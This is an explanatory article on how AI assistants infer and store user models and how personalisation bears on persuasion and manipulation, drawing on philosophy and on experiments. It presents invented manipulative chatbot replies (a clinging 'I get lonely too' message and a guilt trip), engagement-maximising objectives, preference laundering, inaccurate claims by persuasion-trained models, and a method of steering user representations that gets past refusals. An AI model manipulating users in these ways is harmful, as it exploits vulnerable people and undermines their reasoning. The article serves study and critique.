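# How methods for understanding users can be turned to manipulating people and AI systems

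## User models, persuasion and manipulation: the basic ideas

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer better when they know something about who is asking. A nurse and a frightened teenager who ask about chest pain need different replies. Assistants therefore infer facts about people from what they type, many keep notes between conversations, and developers train them on users' approval. A *user model* is whatever a system infers or stores about a person and uses to predict how that person will respond. *Personalisation* means changing the system's output according to that model.

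A good prediction of how someone will respond is as useful to a swindler as to a doctor. *Persuasion*, in the broad sense, is any attempt to change a person's beliefs or behaviour by communication. *Manipulation* is influence that bypasses or weakens the target's ability to reason about a decision. Much recent research is driven by the worry that a system that gets better at understanding people also gets better at manipulating them, whether or not anyone intended it. Persuasion techniques developed on people also change how AI systems behave.

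### Four steps and a formula

Helpful and manipulative systems go through the same four steps. They infer something about the person, choose a message, observe the response and adjust. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) describes such a loop for robots. The robot collects data on its user, builds a model of the user's preferences, traits and habits, changes its behaviour to match, and then checks whether the model still fits. If recent behaviour contradicts an old guess, the robot can ask the user or try something new. A robot tutor that matches its feedback to a child's pace works this way, and so would a robot that learned which tone of voice makes a child give in.

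The choice of message can be written as a formula. Let *u* be the user model, *M* the set of messages the system could send, *o* an outcome, and *V(o)* the value that the system's objective puts on that outcome. The system picks

$$m^{*}=\arg\max_{m\in M}\ \sum_{o}P(o\mid m,u)\,V(o)$$

that is, the message with the highest expected value, given what the system has inferred about this person. Everything learned about the person sits in the probabilities *P*. The purpose sits in *V*. Help and manipulation can use the same *u* and the same *P*, and differ in whose interests *V* represents: the user's, the company's, an advertiser's. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which offers a taxonomy of emotional manipulation by chatbots, makes this the critical feature: the system covertly optimises for an objective that the user has not agreed to and has no reason to suspect.

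The formula is an idealisation. Training makes high-scoring replies more likely, so a chatbot approximates the formula, well or badly, without working through a list of replies and their probabilities. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) say that a system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour raises its reward in training, though the system may not act on that incentive if it lacks the data, training or capacity. A model can also manipulate without an incentive because it learned from internet text in which people manipulate each other. Still, they expect training incentives to account for a significant share of the manipulation that systems learn in practice.

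### A worked example

In an invented case, a user tells an assistant at twenty to midnight, for the fourth night running, that they can't sleep. They have not mentioned a friend in weeks. The assistant's user model now contains the inferences that this person is lonely and sleeps badly. The assistant could reply in three ways.

- Brisk: it's late, screens make it worse, put the phone down.
- Warm: a few minutes of talk, a breathing exercise, and a plan to ring a sister tomorrow.
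- Clinging: "I was hoping you'd write. Stay a while, I get lonely too."

Suppose the evening can end in three ways. The user falls asleep soon (welfare +5, 10 minutes of use), closes the app and lies awake (−1, 2 minutes), or chats until one in the morning (−3, 80 minutes).

| Reply | Asleep soon | Lies awake | Chats until one | Expected welfare | Expected minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 12.2 |
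| Warm | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 23.2 |
| Clinging | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −2.0 | 65.2 |

For the warm reply, the welfare sum is 0.7 × 5 − 0.1 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 2.8. An assistant that maximises the user's welfare sends the warm reply, and one that maximises minutes of use sends the clinging reply. Both assistants use the same probabilities and the same insight into the user.

Real objectives usually combine several goals. If the company adds *k* points of value for every minute of use, the clinging reply scores higher than the warm one once *k* passes 4.8 / 42, or about 0.11. This can happen without anyone wanting the user to sleep badly, if minutes are given slightly too much weight. Minutes are also easy to count, unlike welfare.

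The user model matters because the clinging reply might produce a long night eight times in ten if the user is lonely, but only two times in ten if not. The system can also use this difference to learn whether the user is lonely. If it starts with even odds, one long night after a clinging reply raises the probability of loneliness to 80%, and a second raises it to 94%.

So far *V* covers a single evening. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system can do more over a longer horizon, since it cannot make anyone addicted in one step but might over many. If the assistant maximises minutes over a year, the objective also counts how tonight's message changes the user's behaviour on later evenings. Someone who has stopped ringing their sister will stay up longer, so the objective rewards anything that leads the user to stop ringing her.

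### Kinds of influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) distinguishes the main kinds of influence using the example of a car dealership manager who wants her staff to work late. If she argues that shoppers stay out on summer evenings, so late shifts bring more commission, she is using *rational persuasion*, which offers reasons and evidence that the staff can examine and reject. The paper also counts an open offer of overtime pay as persuasion, because the staff can weigh it and say no. If she threatens to sack anyone who refuses, she is using *coercion*. Coercion leaves only one acceptable option, but it leaves the target's reasoning intact and relies on it, since the staff have to understand the threat. If she has no power to sack anybody, the threat is *deception*, which means causing a false belief.

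On their view, deception is nearly always manipulative, but people can also manipulate others without deceiving them. For example, someone who knows that their partner still feels guilty about last week can manipulate them by truthfully mentioning it during an unrelated argument.

*Nudging* is harder to classify. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave this name to changes in how a choice is presented that steer people predictably without forbidding anything or altering the economic incentives much, such as putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria. Susser and colleagues call a nudge manipulative if it is hidden and exploits a weakness in how people decide. By this test, a nutrition label is not manipulative. They are less sure about Minnesota telling its citizens that 90% of them pay their taxes, because the figure was true but people may not have recognized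 its purpose.

Persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) describes a fitness coach who cites sound evidence on exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also treats harmful manipulation as difficult to separate from legitimate influence.

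### Three accounts of manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence that bypasses *conscious* decision-making, so the target is not aware of it and could not easily become aware. This definition is more usable than the older one, that manipulation bypasses reason, which taken literally covers little beyond hypnosis and subliminal advertising as people imagine them. On their account, manipulators exploit weaknesses and target individuals, and closer targeting makes the manipulation worse. Susser and colleagues' clearest example is a leaked Facebook document, which an Australian newspaper reported on in 2017, about how advertisers could reach teenagers at moments when they felt insecure. Facebook denied that it offered such targeting.

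The standard counterexample to the hidden-influence view is the open guilt trip. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, takes one from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous and spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. He knows this will make her feel guilty, and he hides nothing from her. She does feel guilty, and she cancels. Susser and colleagues would reply that if Janice could have resisted, she was moved by bad reasons, and if she could not, Mike coerced her. This reply is consistent, but it implies that guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure are not manipulation, when most people would count them among the clearest examples. Klenk adds that, on the hidden-influence view, an attempt no longer counts as manipulation if the target sees through it. Whether manipulation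 took place then depends on how alert the victim was, and the obvious remedy becomes educating victims instead of restraining manipulators.

In 1996, Robert Noggle defined manipulation as the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain standards. Beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and emotions should suit the situation. An attempt counts as manipulation only if the person making it thinks the result would fall short. On this account, if Mike tries to make Janice feel extremely guilty and believes she should, he is not manipulating her. Other philosophers apply an objective standard, by which he is manipulating her if that much guilt is out of proportion.

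Susser and colleagues reply with the example of a martini drinker who worries about gaining weight and agrees that an evening of drinking would be a mistake. Friends secretly post articles about the calories in alcohol where the drinker is sure to see them, and the drinker stays sober. The drinker's beliefs are true, the worry is appropriate and the decision is better than it would have been, yet anyone who found out they had been treated this way would feel manipulated. A defender of Noggle could say that the drinker still has one false belief, that the articles turned up by chance. That seems right, but it makes hiddenness part of the account again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) reports that Noggle has since widened the account. In the wider version, manipulation works by inducing a mistake, and giving in to pressure against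 one's better judgement counts as a mistake. The change is meant to cover nagging and peer pressure, but it does little to explain the martini case, because the drinker's choice is not a mistake.

Klenk's own proposal defines manipulation by the manipulator's attitude. A person acts manipulatively if they try to get someone to do, think or feel something without caring whether their method shows the target the reasons for it. They would have chosen the method even if it revealed no reasons. This definition covers Mike and the secretive friends, but also parents who get a small child to eat by pretending that the spoon is an aeroplane. Klenk accepts this, and says that manipulation in this sense is often permissible. Calling an act manipulative therefore doesn't imply that it is wrong, and a further test is needed to identify the wrongful cases.

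Klenk's account has a clear advantage when applied to software. Susser and colleagues count influence as manipulation only if somebody intends it to be hidden. An algorithm that tries out notifications and keeps whichever ones hold people's attention has no such intention in the ordinary sense, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers are divided on whether it manipulates. Klenk asks only whether the choice of method depended on whether it gives the person reasons. In the formula above it did not, because *V* scores only outcomes, so a message that explains and a message that frightens get the same score if they lead to the same outcome. A system that really worked like that would be careless in Klenk's sense even if *V* were the user's own welfare.

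### Are the methods neutral?

A common defence of personalisation is that the methods are neutral and only the purpose can be bad. This mostly holds for the inference step. El-Sayed and colleagues find little inherent harm in personalisation. Giving someone with a history of burnout the reasons to take a break that apply to them is part of rational persuasion. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, goes further and argues that a model trained on averaged preferences serves an average user who does not exist. Gârbacea grants that a system that learns someone's values, biases and emotional weak points could use them to manipulate that person, or could slowly shift what they want, but replies that imposing majority preferences on everybody is also manipulation. This stretches the word, because an averaged reply may suit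 a user badly but is not tailored to their weak points.

The defence fails when it comes to the choice of message. El-Sayed and colleagues list manipulative strategies that include fearmongering, threats, social pressure and gaslighting (making people doubt their own judgement). Personalisation makes these strategies more effective, and it is hard to think of a helpful use for most of them. Guilt is a partial exception, since it may be fair to make someone feel guilty about a plan that is seriously wrong, but staying up late is not such a plan.

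The assistant in the midnight example could also send a fourth reply: "You promised your sister you'd look after yourself. Think how let down she'd feel if she could see you now." Suppose this reply gets the user to sleep eight times in ten and leads to each of the two bad endings one time in ten. Its expected welfare is 3.6, compared with 2.8 for the warm reply, so an assistant that considers only how the user's night turns out will send the guilt trip.

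El-Sayed and colleagues draw a distinction that shows what is wrong with that reply. They separate *outcome harm*, which comes from the result of persuasion, from *process harm*, which comes from bypassing a person's reasoning or exploiting its weak points and occurs even if the result is good. Rational persuasion does no process harm but can still cause outcome harm, as when honest arguments for a healthier diet start someone on the way to an eating disorder. Outcomes also vary with the person, since the same advice to count calories helps one user and endangers another who is already underweight. Problems in the process are easier to spot in advance, which is a practical reason to monitor it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measures the two separately, using how often a model tries manipulative techniques (*propensity*) as a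 proxy for process harm and how far people's beliefs and behaviour change (*efficacy*) as a proxy for outcome harm. The EU's legal definition puts more weight on outcomes.

Process harm can go into the formula as a penalty:

$$m^{*}=\arg\max_{m\in M}\ \Big[\sum_{o}P(o\mid m,u)\,V(o)-\lambda H(m,u)\Big]$$

Here *H* measures how far the message bypasses this person's reasoning, and *λ* sets how much that counts. If the guilt trip has an *H* of 1 and the warm reply an *H* of 0, any *λ* above 0.8 restores the warm reply. *H* is hard to measure. The simplest method, which Carroll and colleagues discuss, is to ask people whether they noticed a system influencing them. They point out that people may be mistaken about how the system works, or may say yes because the question suggests it.

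How large *λ* should be is a moral question. Many philosophers hold that manipulation always counts against an act but that other things, such as a good goal, can outweigh it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who manipulates a friend into sticking to her decision to leave an abusive partner. He may be justified on balance, but it would still have been better to find another way. Shlomo Cohen disagrees with the majority view. He argues in a 2025 book that most manipulation is harmless and helps people get along, and that the extreme cases give it a bad name. On the majority view, nothing outweighs the manipulation in the midnight example, because the warm reply was available all along.

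### Two borrowed terms

Harry Brignull, a British user interface designer, coined the term *dark pattern* in 2010 and began collecting examples on a website. A dark pattern is an interface or conversational design that steers users towards outcomes that the designer wants but the users did not intend. One example is a subscription that takes one click to start but a phone call to cancel. Researchers now also apply the term to chatbots, and one benchmark divides chatbot dark patterns into six categories.

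In the late nineteenth century, *social engineering* meant the planned improvement of society or of working life. Telephone and computer hackers later adopted the phrase, and Kevin Mitnick, an American hacker who went to prison for his intrusions, popularized it in his 2002 book *The Art of Deception*. It now means getting people to grant access, money or information by deceiving or pressuring them rather than attacking the technology.

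## What models infer and remember about a user

An assistant can tailor a message only to what it knows about the reader, and people rarely tell it everything. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies advanced AI, used a guessing game to measure how well models infer what people leave out. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) brings together two years of research, including this game. One player, the target, has a personal fact and is told either to answer honestly or to lie. The other, the detective, tries to infer the fact from the conversation. The institute collected 5,060 conversations in which the detectives were people or one of 35 models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

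The honest target resembles an ordinary user, since few people lie to an assistant whose help they want. The lying target resembles someone guarding their privacy, but lying protects that person only if the detective can't tell whether they are lying. Suppose the detective wants to learn whether the target has children, and asks a question to which 80% of parents and 20% of other people would truthfully answer yes. If the target is equally likely to have children or not, an honest yes raises the probability of children to 80%. If the detective knows that the target reverses every answer, a no raises it just as much. But if the target is equally likely to be lying or honest, the answer carries no information, and neither would the answers to a hundred more questions of the same kind. The detective then has to detect the lying itself, for example by asking a question whose true answer the detective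 already knows, or by noticing inconsistencies in the target's story.

In earlier deduction games at the institute, 16,000 people had an incentive to keep information from their conversation partner if that partner was an AI. In a December 2025 talk, *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen said AI systems were "superhuman" at getting that information. This result doesn't separate skill at drawing out information from skill at passing for human. A player who mistook the AI for a person had no reason to hold back, so the model could have won just by asking.

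Chatbots can also get people to volunteer more personal information. King's College London's *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025) describes chatbots that researchers designed to collect personal data. These chatbots got users to reveal up to 12.5 times more of it. The most effective ones responded sympathetically and told relatable stories.

### Guessing from ordinary writing

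A model can often infer personal details about people without talking to them. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave language models comments that real people had posted on Reddit and asked for the writer's location, income, sex and other attributes. GPT-4, then the strongest model, guessed correctly on its first try about 85% of the time. Using the models cost roughly a hundredth as much as using human readers. In one of the paper's examples, a writer complains about waiting at an intersection to make a "hook turn". Drivers make these turns in Melbourne, so the complaint reveals the writer's city without naming it.

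People had labelled the Reddit profiles by reading them, so the test covered only attributes that a careful human could also work out, and it doesn't show that models can infer more than that. Models do reduce the effort involved. A human investigator might spend an afternoon on one stranger, but a company can run a model over every message its users send. Staab and colleagues also found that software for anonymising text gave little protection, because it removes names and addresses but leaves in clues like the hook turn.

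Gârbacea adds that a person's preferences about communication style or reading topics can help predict their political views, health conditions and financial status. An assistant that learns these preferences only to get its tone right therefore also holds evidence about matters the user never raised.

### Reading the user model inside a network

These studies judge what a model has inferred by what it writes. Researchers can also look inside. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which it recalculates at each of its layers. If the activations differ systematically between, say, older and younger users, then a simple classifier can learn to tell the two apart. Such a classifier is a *linear probe*. To train one, researchers collect conversations with users whose age group they know, record the activations *h* at some layer, and fit a list of weights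 *w* and a constant *b* so that

$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

comes out close to 1 for older users and close to 0 for younger ones. The function *σ* turns any number into a probability. The weights *w* also define a direction in the space of possible activations, and moving along it makes the probe's reading go up. Researchers can therefore change the activations while the model is running:

$$h'=h+\alpha\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

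This is called *steering*, and *α* sets its strength. If the score inside the brackets is −1, the probe gives a 27% probability that the user is older. Adding enough of the direction to raise the score by 3 increases that probability to 88%, without any new input from the user.

A good reading shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it, because a network carries plenty of information that has no effect on its replies. Steering tests whether the model uses it by pushing the activations along the direction associated with, for example, older users. If the replies change as one would expect for an older user, the direction probably plays some part in how the model treats people. The evidence is weaker if the push has to be very large, since a large push can disturb many other things at once.

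Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, used both techniques on an openly available version of Meta's LLaMA 2. They had language models play users of different ages, genders, education levels and socioeconomic statuses, and trained probes on the resulting conversations. A dashboard next to the chat window showed the probes' readings, which changed as the conversation went on. Users could override a reading, and the system would then steer the activations so that the chatbot answered as if it were talking to someone of the chosen age or class.

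The 19 people who tried the dashboard liked seeing what the chatbot assumed about them. Changing the settings helped them find biased behaviour, because the same question could get a different answer when only the chatbot's assumptions about the user changed. Such bias is otherwise hard to notice, since each user normally sees only the answer meant for them. The study was small, and its probes were trained on users invented by language models, so a probe meant to identify poor users may partly detect stereotypes of poor people.

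The method isn't restricted to age and education. A developer could train a probe for loneliness in the same way and use its reading to decide when to suggest calling a friend, or when to offer a paid subscription. The method also doesn't require a dashboard, so whoever runs the model can read and change the user model without telling the user. Users of a commercial chatbot normally can't access its activations. They therefore depend on the operator to share a dashboard, which shows only the traits for which somebody has trained a probe.

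Steering the user model can also undo safety training. In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) studied how a model's picture of its user affects whether it reveals harmful content. Changing that picture drew the content out more effectively than trying to suppress the model's refusals directly. With some assumed users, the model interpreted dangerous requests more charitably. This makes some sense, because a question about poisons means something different coming from a toxicologist. But an error in the user model, or an attack on it, can then lead the model to reveal harmful content as well as reply in the wrong tone.

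Researchers also steer the assistant's own manner. Gausen describes a study in which colleagues used steering to make versions of a model that were more or less eager to form a relationship with the user, then tracked people's attachment to them. Steering suits an experiment better than asking the model to be a bit friendlier, because the researchers can set its strength. A company could use the same control to find the strength that is most habit-forming.

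### Where an assistant keeps what it learns

Activations last only while the model is processing a conversation. To remember a user next week, the system has to store something, and the simplest option is text. ChatGPT has "custom instructions" in which users describe themselves and how they want it to answer, and Gemini has a similar feature called "personal context". Assistants can also summarise old conversations or draw on other apps. The system puts this material into the prompt, the text the model reads before it replies, and the model stays the same for everybody.

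Gârbacea describes alternatives that store the user model as numbers. A system can represent each user by an *embedding*, a list of numbers that it updates as it learns more, so that people with similar preferences have similar lists. It can also train a small set of extra weights for each user and load them when that user logs in. This is practical on a large scale because a single graphics processor can serve thousands of these sets. Gârbacea argues that prompts mostly affect surface behaviour and that long histories must be compressed into summaries that lose detail, whereas training can change a model more deeply.

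Whether a system stores what it learns about a user as text or as an embedding affects the user's control as well as performance. Someone can read the note "recently divorced, worries about money" and delete it. The same fact is much harder to find when it is spread across the numbers of an embedding, and deleting it may mean deleting everything else the system has learned. Gârbacea wants users to be able to view, correct and delete their learned preferences, and asks for preference models that people can inspect. Those goals favour text, or at least embeddings with good probes to show what they encode.

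Memory controls govern only what the system stores, so deleting a note doesn't stop the model from inferring the same information from a later message. For example, a user who deletes a note about their divorce and then asks how to split the children's holidays has given the model that information again.

### Five days of relationship advice

In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested how two kinds of personalisation affect people. They recruited participants online and analysed the results of 992 who talked to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. Each conversation lasted 15 to 20 minutes and had a set topic, such as personal boundaries or how to repair a strained friendship.

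All participants first filled in a long questionnaire about their personality, life events and habits. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three chatbots. The control chatbot received no information about the participant or earlier conversations. The *survey-based* chatbot received a summary of the participant's questionnaire, in which a high score for "need for cognition" became "likes mental challenges". The *memory-based* chatbot received a summary of earlier conversations, which the researchers updated after each day. In the previous section's formula, the experiment added information to the user model *u* but did not change the objective *V*, since all three chatbots had the goal of giving good advice.

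| Outcome | Over the five days | Memory, compared with control | Survey, compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | Rose in all groups | No difference | No difference |
| Perceived competence and usefulness | Rose in all groups | No difference | No difference |
| How intimate people thought the conversations were | Rose in all groups | No difference | No difference |
| Personal disclosures counted in the messages | Rose in all groups | Rose faster | No clear difference |
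| Stated willingness to follow the advice | Rose in all groups | Lower on day one | Lower on day one, then partly caught up |
| Comfort asking human experts for advice | Fell in the control group | No difference | Higher |
| Accepting impossible suggestions | Measured at the end | No difference | No difference |
| Regret and creepiness | Measured at the end | No difference | No difference |

Both personalised groups rated their chatbot as much better informed about them than the control group did, but closeness rose by an average of 0.15 points per session whether or not the chatbot was personalised. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure mattered more than personalisation. That is a fair reading of the differences between groups, but every group used a chatbot, so the study can't separate the effect of the conversations from that of thinking and answering questions about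 one's relationships every day for a week.

The most interesting result for privacy is that the number of pieces of personal information in people's messages grew faster with the memory-based chatbot than with the control. Yet people in the memory group did not report having more intimate conversations. Perhaps they shared more without noticing, or perhaps they shared more small things that did not feel intimate. The evidence for greater disclosure is thin. Averaged over the five days, the memory group made 3.34 disclosures and the control group 3.04, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. If the result holds up, a chatbot that remembers what people say leads them to tell it more, which gives it more to remember.

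Oddly, on the first day both personalised groups were less willing than the control group to act on the chatbot's advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it presumptuous when a chatbot seems to know them before they have built any rapport. This could explain the survey group's reluctance but not the memory group's, because the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember on day one. The researchers acknowledge this problem in a footnote. Both personalised chatbots had instructions on how to personalise, which the control lacked, and the instructions alone may have made the advice less appealing. By day five the survey group had closed about half the gap with the control group.

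After five days, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. Comfort with human advisers fell in the control and memory groups, but the survey group stayed about as comfortable with friends and experts as before. The researchers guess that a chatbot reciting facts from a questionnaire is recognisably a machine, while one that picks up yesterday's conversation feels more like a person and so competes with people. This explanation is plausible but untested. Among the study's preregistered outcomes, the difference for experts was the only effect of personalisation that survived correction for the number of tests. The results on disclosure counts and willingness to follow advice were exploratory and uncorrected, so one or two of them may be due to chance.

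The null results do not show that personalisation is harmless. The researchers had planned for 380 people per group, enough to detect fairly small effects reliably, but ended up with about 330. They could have missed smaller effects, which would add up across hundreds of millions of users. They had also removed a likely source of trouble after a two-day pilot with 119 people. The model had sometimes escalated the emotional content of a conversation, so they rewrote the instructions for all three chatbots to prevent it, whereas a company measuring minutes of use might have kept the original instructions.

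The biggest gap in the experiment is that the chatbots used only what people had stated and were instructed not to speculate about anything else. It did not test the kind of inference that *Beyond Memorization* measured, in which a model works out what the user has not said. People may react differently to a chatbot that has guessed they are depressed than to one that repeats what they wrote on a form. They may also not react at all, because they don't know that it has guessed.

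Other research partly supports the modest findings. Akbulut and colleagues note that personal data has added little to how persuasive political arguments are. But five days of relationship advice from a chatbot meant only to help is a weak test of what a user model can do when used for another goal.

### The case for learning individual preferences

That study measured little benefit from personalisation, but Gârbacea gives the fullest argument for wanting it. Developers usually train a model on many people's judgements of which of two replies is better, and combine these into a single reward signal. If 60% of the judges like direct answers and 40% prefer answers with caveats, training pushes the model towards directness. The other 40% get a worse assistant, and the training treats their disagreement as noise. Someone who is in the minority on length, formality and technical detail is badly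 served on all three. The people who supply the judgements are disproportionately Western, educated and English-speaking, so the mismatch is worse for everyone else.

Gârbacea calls personalisation a Pareto improvement, meaning that some users gain and nobody loses, which would be true if the system always guessed correctly. Among 100 users with the 60/40 split, a system that identifies each user's preference correctly 90% of the time would satisfy 36 of the 40 who want caveats, where the averaged model satisfied none. But it would satisfy only 54 of the 60 who want directness, leaving six worse off than under the averaged model. The total would still rise from 60 to 90, which is a strong argument for personalising even though some users lose. If the guesses were right less than 60% of the time, the averaged model would do better overall. Asking users what they want avoids much of this problem,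 and Gârbacea recommends it when the system is unsure.

There is evidence that personalisation helps. Gârbacea cites improvements of 15 to 30% on LaMP, which tests whether a model can reproduce a particular person's choices and writing. Matching past behaviour isn't necessarily useful, since people don't always want more of what they did before. More directly, *PRISM-X* (Kirk et al., 2026, cited in Akbulut et al.) found that users preferred a model trained on their own preferences both to an unpersonalised model and to one that had their details in its prompt. The strongest examples are practical. A patient and a doctor, for instance, need different explanations of the same diagnosis, and a single explanation pitched between them would suit neither.

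Systems could still manipulate users by slowly shifting what they want. Gârbacea calls this "preference laundering" because the system's own aims end up looking like the users' wishes. A related problem can arise even without a commercial motive. A system that fits someone's current tastes too closely may keep them from encountering challenges that would have changed their mind.

Gârbacea proposes *bounded personalisation*, which sorts an assistant's behaviour into three categories. The assistant may freely adapt its tone, format, length and level of expertise to the user. Facts, safety information and anything that could hurt third parties must be the same for everyone. For sensitive subjects, vulnerable people and emotionally charged conversations, the assistant may personalise only with safeguards such as transparency and user control. Gârbacea also says the assistant should show users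 a range of viewpoints, and thinks this need not conflict with their wishes, because many people would rather not be in a filter bubble and an assistant can learn that preference too.

This is a sensible scheme for dealing with misinformation. Two users with different politics would get the same unemployment figures, perhaps in different words. It works less well for manipulation, because it separates free from fixed behaviour mainly by whether the effects reach beyond the user, and manipulation usually harms the user. Tone is also one of the main means of manipulation. In the midnight example, the warm and clinging replies don't contradict each other on facts. They differ largely in tone, which Gârbacea lists among the things that are clearly appropriate to personalise.

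The midnight conversation would probably count as emotionally charged, which would put it in the middle category. That category's safeguards would let the user see and delete the system's inference that they were lonely, but by the next night the model could have inferred it again from the hour and the messages. A rule about how the assistant uses the inference would protect this user. The assistant could take loneliness into account when suggesting a call to the sister, but not when trying to prolong the chat.

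## Political persuasion experiments: how much does personalisation add?

Political campaigns have long tried to tailor their messages to individual voters, a practice called *microtargeting*. It became notorious when the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used data on 50 million Facebook users to target advertisements in the 2016 American presidential election. Language models make microtargeting far cheaper because they can write a different argument for every voter. But tailoring is only worthwhile if it persuades people better than a good general argument does. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) tested this in three experiments, in which 19 language models argued with 76,977 adults in the UK about 707 political issues. Tailoring made the models only slightly more persuasive.

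### Measuring a change of opinion

Participants first rated their agreement with several statements on an issue from 0 to 100 and explained their view in a text box. Most then chatted with a model instructed to persuade them of a particular position, and afterwards they rated the statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, adjusted for initial ratings.

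The persuasive conversations took about nine minutes on average and moved people by an average of 9.4 points, or 15.2 points among those who had disagreed at the start. These averages don't measure how many people changed sides, since an effect of 10 points can mean that everybody moved by 10 or that a fifth of people moved by 50 and the rest didn't move.

The researchers randomly varied the model, its training, its instructions and whether it had information about the participant. This let them estimate what each change added.

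| Change | Compared with | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 release of GPT-4o | August 2024 release | 3.50 |
| Persuasion training, open models | Ordinary chat training | 2.32 |
| Persuasion training, commercial models | The same models without it | 0.63 |
| Instruction to supply facts and evidence | Instruction to be as persuasive as possible | 2.29 |
| Ten times the computing power in training | The smaller amount | 1.59 |
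| Personalisation | No personalisation | 0.43 |

The persuasion training that worked applied the formula for choosing a message almost literally. The researchers trained a reward model to predict, from the conversation so far, how much a reply would change the participant's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest prediction. The drafts were the set *M*, and the change in opinion was *V*. This method raised the persuasive effect of a small version of Meta's Llama, which can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9. The trained model matched or beat the August 2024 release of GPT-4o, a far larger model. That rise is probably the source of the paper's headline figure, a gain of up to 51% from training. Training models only to imitate successful conversations gave no clear gain.

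The other headline figure, 27%, is the gain from instructing models to supply facts and evidence. Models given that instruction moved people by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for models given no particular strategy. The two percentages aren't quite comparable, since 27% is an average over many models and 51% seems to be the best case. Two of the eight strategies, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than no strategy. Moral reframing ties the argument to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing draws out the listener's views before arguing. Both depend on understanding the person, so their failure fits the weak results for personalisation.

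The estimate for the effect of model size is less certain. Among open models given the same chat training, a tenfold increase in computing power added 1.83 points. Among commercial models, the researchers found no reliable relation, because each company trains its models differently and those differences outweigh the effect of size. The two releases of GPT-4o in the table probably took about the same computing power to train, yet their results differ by more than the gain predicted from a hundredfold increase.

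Hackenburg and colleagues tested three kinds of personalisation. In the simplest, the model's prompt contained the participant's first rating and written explanation. In the other two, the researchers trained either the chatbot or the reward model on those details plus nine more, including age, education, party and trust in AI. No version added more than one point, and the average gain was 0.43 points, less than a twentieth of the effect of a typical conversation.

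These experiments measured the benefit of giving the chatbot a file on the participant in advance. Even without the file, the chatbot could respond to whatever the participant typed, and people who argue about a policy soon reveal what they care about. The experiments therefore show that a file adds little to what a model learns in nine minutes of conversation, but adapting to the listener may still help to persuade them.

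### More claims, less accuracy

The most persuasive conversations contained the most information, which the researchers measured by counting fact-checkable claims. The March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when instructed to supply information, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Across the eight strategies, each extra claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion, so personalisation added about as much persuasion as one and a half extra claims. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable variation between experimental conditions, and 75% among commercial models.

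Many of the extra claims were false. A model with web search rated every claim for accuracy, and on a sample its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers. Overall, it rated 81% of claims as more accurate than not. For the March 2025 GPT-4o, this share was 62% when the model was instructed to supply information and 78% under other instructions. The researchers also used the conversations' settings to pick out the 500 they expected to be most persuasive. These moved people by 15.9 points and contained about 22 claims each, of which 30% were inaccurate. This works out to six or seven false claims per conversation, compared with about one in an average conversation.

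The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors look like a by-product of quantity, because a model that must keep producing evidence will presumably run out of good evidence sooner or later. Listeners still hear false claims, and a company that trained a model only for persuasion would make it less accurate without intending to.

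### Why other studies found larger effects

Two well-known studies made tailoring look much more powerful. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's models write advertisements and political appeals for people with particular traits, then showed these messages to participants whose traits they had measured. Extraverts, for instance, tended to prefer an iPhone advert written for "someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". The researchers tested 33 such effects with 1,788 people, and 20 were statistically significant. Telling people that an AI had written the adverts to suit different personalities made no clear difference.

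In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 participants hold short debates with either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than with a human opponent who lacked them. Equivalently, GPT-4 with these facts was more persuasive than the human 64.4% of the time when the two were not equally persuasive.

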